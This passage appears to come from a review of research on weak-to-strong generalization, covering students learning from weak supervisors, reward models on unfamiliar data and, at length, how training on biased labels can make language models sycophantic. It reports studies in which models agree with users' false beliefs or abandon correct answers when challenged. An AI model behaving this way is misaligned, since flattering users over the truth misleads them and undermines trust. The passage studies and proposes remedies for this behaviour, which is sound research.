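Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the number of labels alone can let a student beat its supervisor. In their first model, supervisor and student use the same features and both fit their data exactly by linear regression, so the student has no advantage in ability. But if the student has fewer labels than adjustable weights, it can reproduce only part of the supervisor's function. It misses too much of the true pattern if it has too few labels and takes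 on the supervisor's noise if it has too many, but within a range in between it can beat its supervisor. The range depends on the noise and on how quickly the strength of the features falls off, and in some cases there are two separate ranges.

In their second model, the student has more features than the supervisor, and how much of the supervisor's error it learns depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. Adding too many labels eventually removes the gain when labels are scarcer, but more labels help when features are scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite distillation research by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that more labels from the supervisor eventually removed the gain in language models, even when the student had much greater capacity. The loss of accuracy within one epoch in the OpenAI experiment looks similar. In the linear models, though, the supervisor's errors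 come from noise and limited data. The student could learn a consistent human bias, such as distrust of an unfamiliar idiom, from very few labels.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models a reward as the sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the space of inputs. Pre-training narrows the student's search to a small subspace that contains the right direction for each task, but doesn't identify the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network trained on one task, and its internal features align almost exactly with that task's direction. Its labels help the student find the direction within the subspace.

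Because the student searches only the subspace, the amount of training it needs depends on the size of the subspace rather than the whole input. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a subspace of 100 dimensions would take about 1,000 steps. But the supervisor's error must be at most about 0.1 in this example, and its errors limit how precise the student's direction is guaranteed to be. Awano and Suzuki also show that the student keeps its features for other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the correct reward can erase features similar to the target. That comparison changes the inputs and the form of the training signal as well as the labels, so it does not show that weak labels themselves protect the student's knowledge.

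This mechanism explains how a student could learn quickly from a mostly reliable supervisor. It offers little protection against a supervisor with a strong, consistent bias, because that supervisor's labels would train the student toward different answers.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

Most of these experiments draw their test cases from the same source as the training data, but a deployed reward model will have to score other kinds of prompts and responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others. It used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Within each group, the datasets could differ in prompts, response style and how people judged the responses.

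The weak supervisor learned from human labels on half of the training data, then labelled the other half for the student. The experiments used two families of models, Llama and Qwen. The supervisor had one billion parameters in Llama and 1.7 billion in Qwen, and the student had eight billion in both. The results are averages over three runs.

A Llama student trained on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its supervisor by 1.74 percentage points on new cases from that dataset, and by 5.79 and 0.60 points on the other two helpfulness datasets. A Qwen student trained on another helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, did 3.06 points worse than its supervisor on new cases from that dataset and about the same on the others.

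Le and colleagues emphasise how unreliable the gains are, but under naive fine-tuning the students outperformed their supervisors in 9 of 12 tests on the training dataset and in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets. They fell short of strong models trained on human labels by an average of 1.01 points on the training dataset and 6.37 points on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of the latter to weak supervision. Most of that 6.37-point shortfall would have remained with correct labels, because preferences learned from one dataset do not transfer fully to another.

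They also tested a method that penalises the student when its internal activations on a response drift from those of a frozen copy of the original model. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the gain over the supervisor rose from 1.71 to 3.57 points on that dataset and from 1.46 to 8.19 points on one of the others. On average, the method cut the part of the shortfall due to weak supervision from 1.15 to 0.23 points, but one Qwen student trained this way was still 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on another dataset. The average improvement suggests that training on weak labels can displace useful knowledge, although the experiments do not establish that drift is the cause.

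The main results measure accuracy, so they do not show how often students repeated their supervisors' errors. PGR is also hard to interpret in these tests, because the supervisor was sometimes nearly as accurate as the ceiling. In one case, a gain of 0.45 points gave a PGR of 173% because the ceiling was about 0.26 points above the supervisor.

### Human supervisors may be easier to imitate

The students in the OpenAI experiment had learned from human text, so they had probably learned little about the typical errors of small language models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their experiment may understate how readily future models will learn human errors.

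The caveat is most serious for the inverse-scaling result. If larger students copied less because small models' errors are unfamiliar and hard to fit, the trend might reverse with human supervisors, since larger models tend to be better at predicting people. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their larger students may have been worse at imitation than the smaller ones. If the trend arose mainly because larger models share fewer errors with their supervisors, some of it should remain with human supervisors, but only for errors that training doesn't teach.

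The synthetic tests are more informative here, because they vary how easily the student can predict the errors while accuracy stays the same. The student gained very little when it could compute the supervisor's answers from its own features or when those answers appeared in the prompt. Both tests are extreme, since no model can predict a person perfectly. Reviewers also make careless mistakes and disagree with one another, and a student should be able to filter out much of that inconsistency. It is likely to learn the errors that reviewers make consistently and that depend on something it can detect, such as length or an unfamiliar idiom.

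Experiments with small-model supervisors cannot measure how much human error is of this kind. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether their results hold when third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. The labels would then contain human errors, and adults could still supply the correct answers.

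## Whether learned errors turn into sycophancy

A student that has learned to reject programs with an unfamiliar idiom has copied an error, but it isn't sycophantic if it gives everyone the same wrong answer. A sycophantic student would call the same program buggy or correct depending on what the person asking thinks.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the work they reviewed. Some studies describe a fictional person in the prompt and check whether the answers shift toward that person's views. Others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, put misleading words in the question, or pair an image with a false description. In the fifth approach, a second language model judges the responses. None of the reviewed studies measured how people perceive the behaviour. Batzner and colleagues also note that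 the "Are you sure?" test does not separate sycophancy from ordinary instability, since a model may change an answer it would not have given consistently anyway. A model can therefore score high on one test and low on another, which makes it harder to determine where sycophancy comes from.

### From label errors to agreement

The argument that training on wrong labels produces sycophancy has three premises:

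1. The supervisor's errors line up with opinions that the model can see in the prompt or infer from it.
2. Agreeing with those opinions is a simple rule that fits the errors.
3. The rule carries over to new people and new tasks.

The reviewer's mistakes about idioms don't match any opinion in the prompt, because the prompt contains only a program. But when people rate an assistant's replies to users, the prompt may reveal the user's beliefs, either by stating them or by asking something like why so-called experts lie about the climate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a mistaken user: the agreeable reply may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but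 they have not tested this.

Extending the running example shows how strong the link must be. Suppose each of the 1,000 programs comes with its programmer's opinion of whether it works, and the programmers are wrong about 300. The supervisor sides with the programmer on 160 of those 300 and makes its other 40 errors on the remaining 700. A student that always agrees with the programmer matches 660 + 160 = 820 labels, while a student that is always right matches 800. If the supervisor had sided with the mistaken programmers only 140 times and made 60 other errors, the student that always agrees would match 780 labels, and the student that is always right would still match 800.

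Whenever the programmer is right, the two students give the same answer. So the student that agrees with the programmer fits the labels better only if the supervisor sides with mistaken programmers more than half the time. Training still has some effect below that point. When 140 of the 300 labels match the programmer's answer, a student that knew every answer would lower its loss by becoming much less confident whenever the programmer disagreed with it.

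Agreement is also easy to learn because the student only has to read the opinion in the prompt, not work out why the supervisor went wrong. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that this tendency can help or hurt. When the truth is the simplest fit to the labels, the student may correct scattered errors. When a simple bad rule removes a lot of loss, training is likely to find it, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example.

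Some evidence suggests that the rule carries over. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on problems about greatest common divisors. In each training example the user proposed a correct solution, and the target response praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. After training, the model also confirmed wrong solutions, and the sycophancy extended to other tasks.

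No label in that experiment was false, so sycophancy can arise without wrong labels. In the data, the right solution was always the one the user had proposed. Wrong labels that follow the user's opinion would make sycophancy worse, because they would favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

### When every prompt contains the supervisor's opinion

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of the first two premises. They added the weak label to every prompt as a speaker's opinion, "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and then asked what the student thought. The student could match every label by repeating the opinion.

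| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the opinion in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With naive fine-tuning, the students were almost exactly as accurate as their supervisors. The confidence loss kept almost none of its benefit on average, although it still helped on several tasks. This matters to anyone relying on it, because its good results came from tasks where the supervisor's errors were hard to predict.

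This is strong evidence that students will use an opinion that predicts the label perfectly, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a real user's opinion is only loosely related to a rater's judgement. The student may have learned to copy a word from a fixed place in the prompt without treating it as someone's opinion. The reported result is also for prompts in the same format. Burns and colleagues did not report whether these students would agree with a different speaker or return to better answers once the opinion was removed.

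### How preference training can amplify agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when the opinion and the label are only loosely linked. They study preference training, which uses a reward model to train an assistant. For prompts that convey a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

If training reaches the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model, their result for one prompt amounts to

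odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response earns half a point more than every correcting one. Agreement then rises to 29% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 4. If agreement started at 1%, it would rise to only 1.6% and 7%. A model that is already confident of the truth, whatever the user says, therefore has some protection.

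Under low optimization pressure, agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more reward on average. Under high pressure, extreme rewards matter more, so a few correcting responses with very high rewards can make agreement fall instead. The same pattern holds for best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The difference in average reward must come from the raters. Shapira and colleagues define a bias measure by pairing each agreeing response with each correcting one, taking the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, and averaging over the pairs. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this measure equals the difference in average reward. It can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a strong dislike of the worst flattery can outweigh a mild general preference for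 agreement. For example, if 95% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons and the other 5% win only one in 10,000, agreeing responses win 57% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.08.

When the reward model can't represent the preferences exactly, the theory guarantees that the learned reward favours agreement only if the bias exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's error. If the model's probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all lie between 10% and 90%, the margin is 0.22, equivalent to raters choosing the agreeing response about 55.5% of the time.

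To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues scored responses with three public reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses received higher rewards on average. Best-of-N selection then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Separately, a model was more sycophantic after training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, than before.

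The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred an encouraging tone. The prompts are also imperfect. For example, one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, but agreeing with that is not really an error. Still, the best-of-N test used responses that a different model generated without those instructions, which makes it harder to attribute the whole result to style.

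They also derive the smallest change that stops preference training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty of ln(m₁/m₀)/β from the reward for agreeing responses. In the example above, the penalty equals the half point that agreement had gained, and the model would still agree 20% of the time. They haven't tested this correction, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty applies only where the user's belief is false. A developer with a weak supervisor may not know which beliefs are false, and penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

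### Sycophancy at earlier stages of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. They tested three open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training: the pre-trained base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the model after preference training, and the final release.

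Three tests measured sycophancy, and higher scores mean more of it. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when challenged. The opinion test measures how often it takes the user's side on politics, philosophy and language research, and a score of 50% is neutral. The social test covers advice and counts responses that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing.

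| Test | Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
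| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons (by 4.2 percentage points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training.

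That 92% slightly understates the later stage's importance. It comes from Tülu on the opinion test, where a model with no leaning toward the user would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, supervised fine-tuning produced 83% of the later sycophancy. The largest single rise after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo on the opinion test, and it came in a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training.

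Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, and scored the training data by it. Supervised fine-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples, and the models had trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. The highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a friendly tone. In all three model families, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones, so the preference data did reward this direction, even though sycophancy didn't always rise on the tests.

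Stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the supervised data. Some of the sycophancy that appears at the supervised stage could therefore have come from those models' preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as an important gap, since they could not trace the sycophancy to its source.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues predict how agreement on a given prompt will change under a given reward, whatever its starting level. Yang and colleagues measure the level of agreement after each training stage, averaged over many prompts. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, average agreement can easily stay level or fall. The studies do support different conclusions about how much of the sycophancy in released models comes from preference training.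 Yang and colleagues have the more direct evidence on this question, though only from three fairly small models.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest why earlier studies of the origin of sycophancy disagreed. Whether a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences it and how confident it was in that answer. If a model gives the right option 80% and a wrong one 10%, the right option leads by ln 8, or 2.1, in log-odds. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong option would not change the answer. The same suggestion would change it if the probabilities were 50% and 25%, because the lead would be only 0.7. A trained model that changes its answer less often than its base model may therefore be just as easily influenced but more confident in its original answer.

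Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure separately how much weight 13 versions of open models gave to a claim in the prompt and how often they gave way to a user's objection. The two behaviours had different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user then objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave way more often than its base model, including those that had only had supervised fine-tuning. When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence should be less likely to give up answers it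 was sure of.

This seems to contradict the base models' high scores in the rebuttal test, but the two tests differ. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, up to ones with justifications and citations, and had a language model judge free-form answers, which are often malformed in base models. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the answer from the model's probabilities.

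Pre-trained models already respond to who makes a claim. This is partly reasonable, because a professor's opinion is evidence. But it means that training a student model on labels that follow people's opinions only has to strengthen this response to produce sycophancy.

None of these studies isolates the effect of wrong labels. Sycophancy that appears after supervised fine-tuning could still come from wrong labels, because the example responses used at that stage are also training targets. To measure the effect of disputed labels, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on the weak labels and another on correct labels for the same cases, then test both on new questions while varying the user's stated opinion.

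### Telling the model how the labels arose

Someone who favours keeping the weak label could reply that the developer can keep it and change the prompt to explain it. If the prompt mentions that the reviewer tends to believe the programmer, agreeing with the programmer is an accurate response to that situation, and the student is less likely to learn to agree everywhere.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is used. Wichers and colleagues propose that the model doesn't learn to show the behaviour unprompted because the instruction accounts for it. In their test with greatest common divisors, they instructed the model, for example, to behave as if the proposed solution were correct. Most instructions of this kind reduced sycophancy on both the original task and others, usually with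 a small loss of accuracy on the original one. Warning the model only after training that the user might be wrong had little effect in any of seven wordings.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked far less well. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly not sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that already produce the unwanted behaviour before training. In this test, the correlation between how much sycophancy an instruction produced and how much it prevented was 0.57, and three instructions that produced a lot of sycophancy prevented little.

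Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of systematic label errors. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. They then tested it on data with the opposite pattern. The best instruction, which told the model during training to rate reviews that mentioned ambiance higher, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong feature did much worse. The developer therefore has to know what the bias is, but a weak supervisor's errors are often a problem because nobody has identified them.

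Evaluation-conditioned training requires less detailed knowledge. Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt so that the model can learn how feedback varies with the evaluator. When they use the trained model, they describe a stricter evaluator than any in training. Inoculation prompting tries to keep what the model learns from bad feedback from affecting normal use, whereas this method relies on the model extending what it learns from that feedback to the stricter evaluator.

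Their arithmetic test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user offered an answer to a one-digit addition problem, right half the time, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The reward depended on s, the evaluator's suggestibility:

| Model's response | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | 1 or s, whichever is higher | s |
| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

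In training, the suggestibility s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. For the final test, the prompt gave it as 0%.

| Training condition | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |

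The untrained model's false agreement and accuracy add up to 100%, which suggests that false agreement is measured as a share of all problems. Half the problems contained a wrong answer, so the untrained model must have accepted nearly all of those answers. Training without descriptions did not create this sycophancy and hardly changed it. The reward formula helps explain why. Averaged over the values of s used in training, accepting a wrong answer earned 1, the same as rejecting it, so the reward favored neither response when the model had no description.

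The test therefore shows that the method can reduce sycophancy a model already has, but not that it prevents wrong labels from causing sycophancy. The feedback was also better than a consistently biased supervisor's would be. Honesty received a higher reward than false agreement whenever the description gave a suggestibility below 67%. This was true of about half the training prompts with wrong answers, and the model could identify them from the description.

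The model learned to use the description in six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three. If those three stayed near the untrained rate, the other six must have averaged about 10%. Harris and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by testing versions during training at a suggestibility lower than any in the training data. A developer who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would have trouble doing this check.

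Their other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. Correct descriptions raised the share of even-handed response pairs from 49.8% to 64.8%. Without this training, the model reached 82.0% with the same request, though it refused more often, so the descriptions undid only part of the harm done by the slanted data.

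Harris and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the description may be wrong. They reply that describing how feedback arises is easier than giving accurate feedback. This is plausible for a known weakness, such as a reviewer who doesn't read long programs, but less so for errors that nobody has noticed. The second is that the model may give little weight to a description of an evaluator unlike any that exists. They think it will take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

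How well the method works should depend on what the student has learned from the wrong labels. A new description of the evaluator can change the answers of a human simulator, but not those of a student that has learned a fixed rule. Even a simulator might respond to a description of a perfect reviewer by simulating a very careful person, who would still be wrong on questions beyond any person's ability.

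## Letting the model's own view win

Explaining a wrong label in the prompt still leaves the label as the training target. Overriding the label changes the target, so training pushes a student that already answers correctly less strongly toward the wrong answer. The best-known method of this kind is the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues tested on yes/no questions.

### How the confidence loss works

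In these tests each weak label is a probability, such as 0.3 for "yes". The confidence loss mixes it with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's rounded answer

The number α is the weight on the student's answer. For each batch of 32 cases, training goes through four steps:

1. The student gives a probability of "yes" for every case.
2. The method picks a threshold that splits the batch in half. The cases above it count as "yes" and the others as "no".
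3. It mixes each rounded answer with the weak label to get the target.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the targets.

The student's answers may have changed by the next batch, so the method works them out again each time.

α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The language students made two passes through the data, so this warm-up takes up 40% of their first pass. During the warm-up, the student learns the task mainly from the weak labels. After that, α stays fixed, and half or three-quarters of the weight in each target is on the student's own answer. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes this part of the loss as self-training. The timing may matter, because the student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* corrects wrong labels early on and can get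 worse again later. Favouring the student's answers early might preserve those corrections.

Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward 0.3. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident.

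Once α reaches 0.5, the label for a case can no longer make the training target favor the answer opposite to the student's. If the student's answer is "yes" and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0, the target for "yes" is still 0.5, or 0.75 with the higher α. The labels still affect the student during the warm-up and through other cases, because every update changes weights the student uses for all its answers.

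The threshold splits the batch in half because the datasets contain about as many "yes" cases as "no" cases. Without it, a student that leaned toward "yes" on almost everything would keep training itself to say "yes". Burns and colleagues found that this balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and a large difference in a few settings. But an even split is only appropriate when the data is balanced. If only 10% of programs are buggy, counting half of each batch as buggy makes at least 40% of the student's rounded answers wrong. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the split from the weak labels, which would bring any supervisor bias about how common bugs are into the student's supposedly independent answers. The balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers.

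### How a faint lean becomes a firm answer

Rounding throws away the student's uncertainty. A student at 0.55, if that is above the threshold, gets the same target as a student at 0.8. The rounded answer pulls harder on the less certain student, because 0.55 is further from 1. If the student had been just below the threshold, the target with α = 0.5 would have been 0.15 instead of 0.65.

The confidence loss reinforces the student's view whether or not that view is right. If the reviewer has found a real bug and the student leans only 55% toward "correct", plain training would probably fix the student's mistake, but the confidence loss makes the student surer of it.

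A standard calculation shows how much a lean of 0.55 should count. If the student's and supervisor's probabilities are well calibrated, the two models err independently, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, the combined probability of each answer is the product of the two models' probabilities for it, rescaled so that the results for "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The student at 0.8 should then move to 0.63 and keep its answer, while the student at 0.55 should move to 0.34 and switch to the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues tried a "product" loss with this target.

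| Method (weak label 0.3) | Target for a student at 0.8 | Target for a student at 0.55 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Product loss | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss. One possible reason is that the product loss's target uses the student's current prediction, so the same label counts as new evidence on every pass and the student drifts toward that label.

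Leaving the student's answer unrounded would also push the student less when it only slightly favors an answer. This version amounts to a penalty on uncertainty, and it pushes a student that gives an answer a probability of 0.8 more than four times as hard as one that gives it 0.55. EleutherAI tested it and did not find it convincingly better than plain fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also found that a penalty of this kind generally did worse than the rounded version when they fine-tuned whole models. So the rounding that amplifies errors may also produce some of the benefit.

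Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, protect the student's view in a less direct way, by swapping the roles of student and label in the loss. Under plain fine-tuning, the pull on the student's score is f − w, where f is the student's probability and w is the weak label. Under the reverse loss it is

f(1 − f) · ln((1 − w)/w)

With w = 0.3, the pull on a student at 0.95 is 0.65 under plain fine-tuning but only 0.04 under the reverse loss. For a student at 0.55, the figures are 0.25 and 0.21. The reverse loss therefore mostly preserves a student's firm views against contrary labels, but not its faint ones. In tests with GPT-2 models on preference data about harmlessness and helpfulness, the reverse loss matched or beat the plain one in 10 of 12 settings. Reverse KL, a closely related loss, beat its plain counterpart in all 12.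 The advantage was smaller with Pythia models. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse losses can amplify a supervisor's biases, since a confident label still pulls hard on an unsure student.

### Results on language tasks

In the OpenAI tests, the confidence loss made the biggest difference when supervisor and student were furthest apart in size. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR across the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to the strong ceiling. Small students did slightly worse with the loss. On some datasets the loss didn't help or even did harm, for example where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

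Most of the improvement came from copying fewer errors. Agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on the cases where the supervisor was wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the peak of true accuracy, rather than relying on held-out weak labels, would have added 15 points of PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

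Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning alone does not explain the result for the largest student. But the conditions were favourable. The largest models often answered these questions well from a prompt alone, so their own answers were worth keeping, and the prompts did not reveal the supervisor's opinion. Other methods worked best on the remaining tasks. For chess, the best method was a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, and for reward modelling it was extra training on the text of the responses, without the preferences.

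### Tests on smaller open models

EleutherAI repeated the test with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor, using α = 0.5. On 4 of its 25 datasets, every model was already nearly perfect. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the other 21. A fair coin would land heads 16 or more times out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, but tests that took account of the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the shortfalls on the other five datasets tended to be larger than the gains.

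This is weak evidence for the confidence loss, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's original result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's scale, and the loss had made little difference in that range in OpenAI's experiments either. The estimate relies on a guess that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters.

Yao and colleagues also found a small gain, with GPT-2 models and preference data about harmlessness. They kept α at 0.2 because their batches had only 16 cases and the confidence term was unstable in small batches. At that setting, the student's answer rarely overrides the supervisor's. If the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability of 0.3, the target is 0.44, which still favors the supervisor's answer. The target favors the student's answer only if that probability is above 0.375. The confidence term consistently worked better with the reverse loss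 than with the plain one.

Other methods adjust α during training instead of fixing it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses such an adaptive loss, and *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) uses an adaptive weight to train a model that compares the quality of videos. How well an adaptive α works depends on the signal that controls it. In the comparison described next, an adaptive loss did worse than plain fine-tuning in four of six tests.

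### Overriding only where the student knows the answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) replace the weak label with the student's own answer only when a classifier predicts that the student can answer the question correctly. They train the classifier on questions from another dataset, ARC, after checking the student's answers against the correct ones. The classifier learns to predict from the question whether the student will get it right. They call its output P(IK), for "probability that I know".

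If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the target. Otherwise, the target is 90% the weak label and 10% an average of the labels in the batch, with more weight on labels from more similar questions. The student learns to do the task and to predict P(IK) at the same time.

On a science dataset, the classifier gave 99.6% to the proposed answer "cancer" for the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It gave 13.4% to "acid snow" for what forms when nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolve in rain.

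The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the stronger Qwen-1.8B. The table gives PGR in percent on science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | Plain fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
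| GPT-2 | Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-2 | Selective overriding | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Plain fine-tuning | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Reverse KL | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective overriding | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

Selective overriding performed best in all six tests. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the confidence loss did better in four tests and reverse KL did better in all six, although reverse KL's gains on SciQ were much smaller.

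However, the selective method also used correct labels from ARC, which the others lacked. One of the paper's comparisons, with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, helps separate the effect of those labels from the effect of overriding. When the student learned to predict P(IK) from ARC but kept every weak label, PGR was 64.4% on SciQ, 33.1% on BoolQ and 29.7% on CosmosQA. When the classifier also chose which labels to replace, without the adjustment from similar questions, PGR rose to 67.0%, 38.1% and 37.7%. So overriding added about 3, 5 and 8 points. On SciQ and BoolQ, more of the gain over plain fine-tuning came from the extra training on ARC than from overriding.

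The classifier may also fail on a new kind of question. Lang, Huang and Li measured how often it gives a higher score to a question the student can answer than to one it can't, where 50% is chance. After training on ARC, the figure was 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It fell to 64% on Winogrande, a harder commonsense test, and to 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even training on GSM8K's own correct answers raised the GSM8K figure only to 69%. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which judge labels to filter them, also need correct labels from a related task and get worse when the type of task changes.

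### The cost on the running example

In the running example, full overriding changes the target in all 220 disputes. This corrects 160 wrong labels but replaces 60 correct ones with wrong answers, so the number of wrong targets falls from 200 to 100.

Suppose instead that the developer overrides the supervisor's labels only in the 140 disputes where the student is most confident, and that the student is right in 130 of them. Only 80 wrong targets would remain. If the student's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, as Lang, Huang and Li found for P(IK) on GSM8K, the student would be right in only about 102 of the 140, and about 136 wrong targets would remain.

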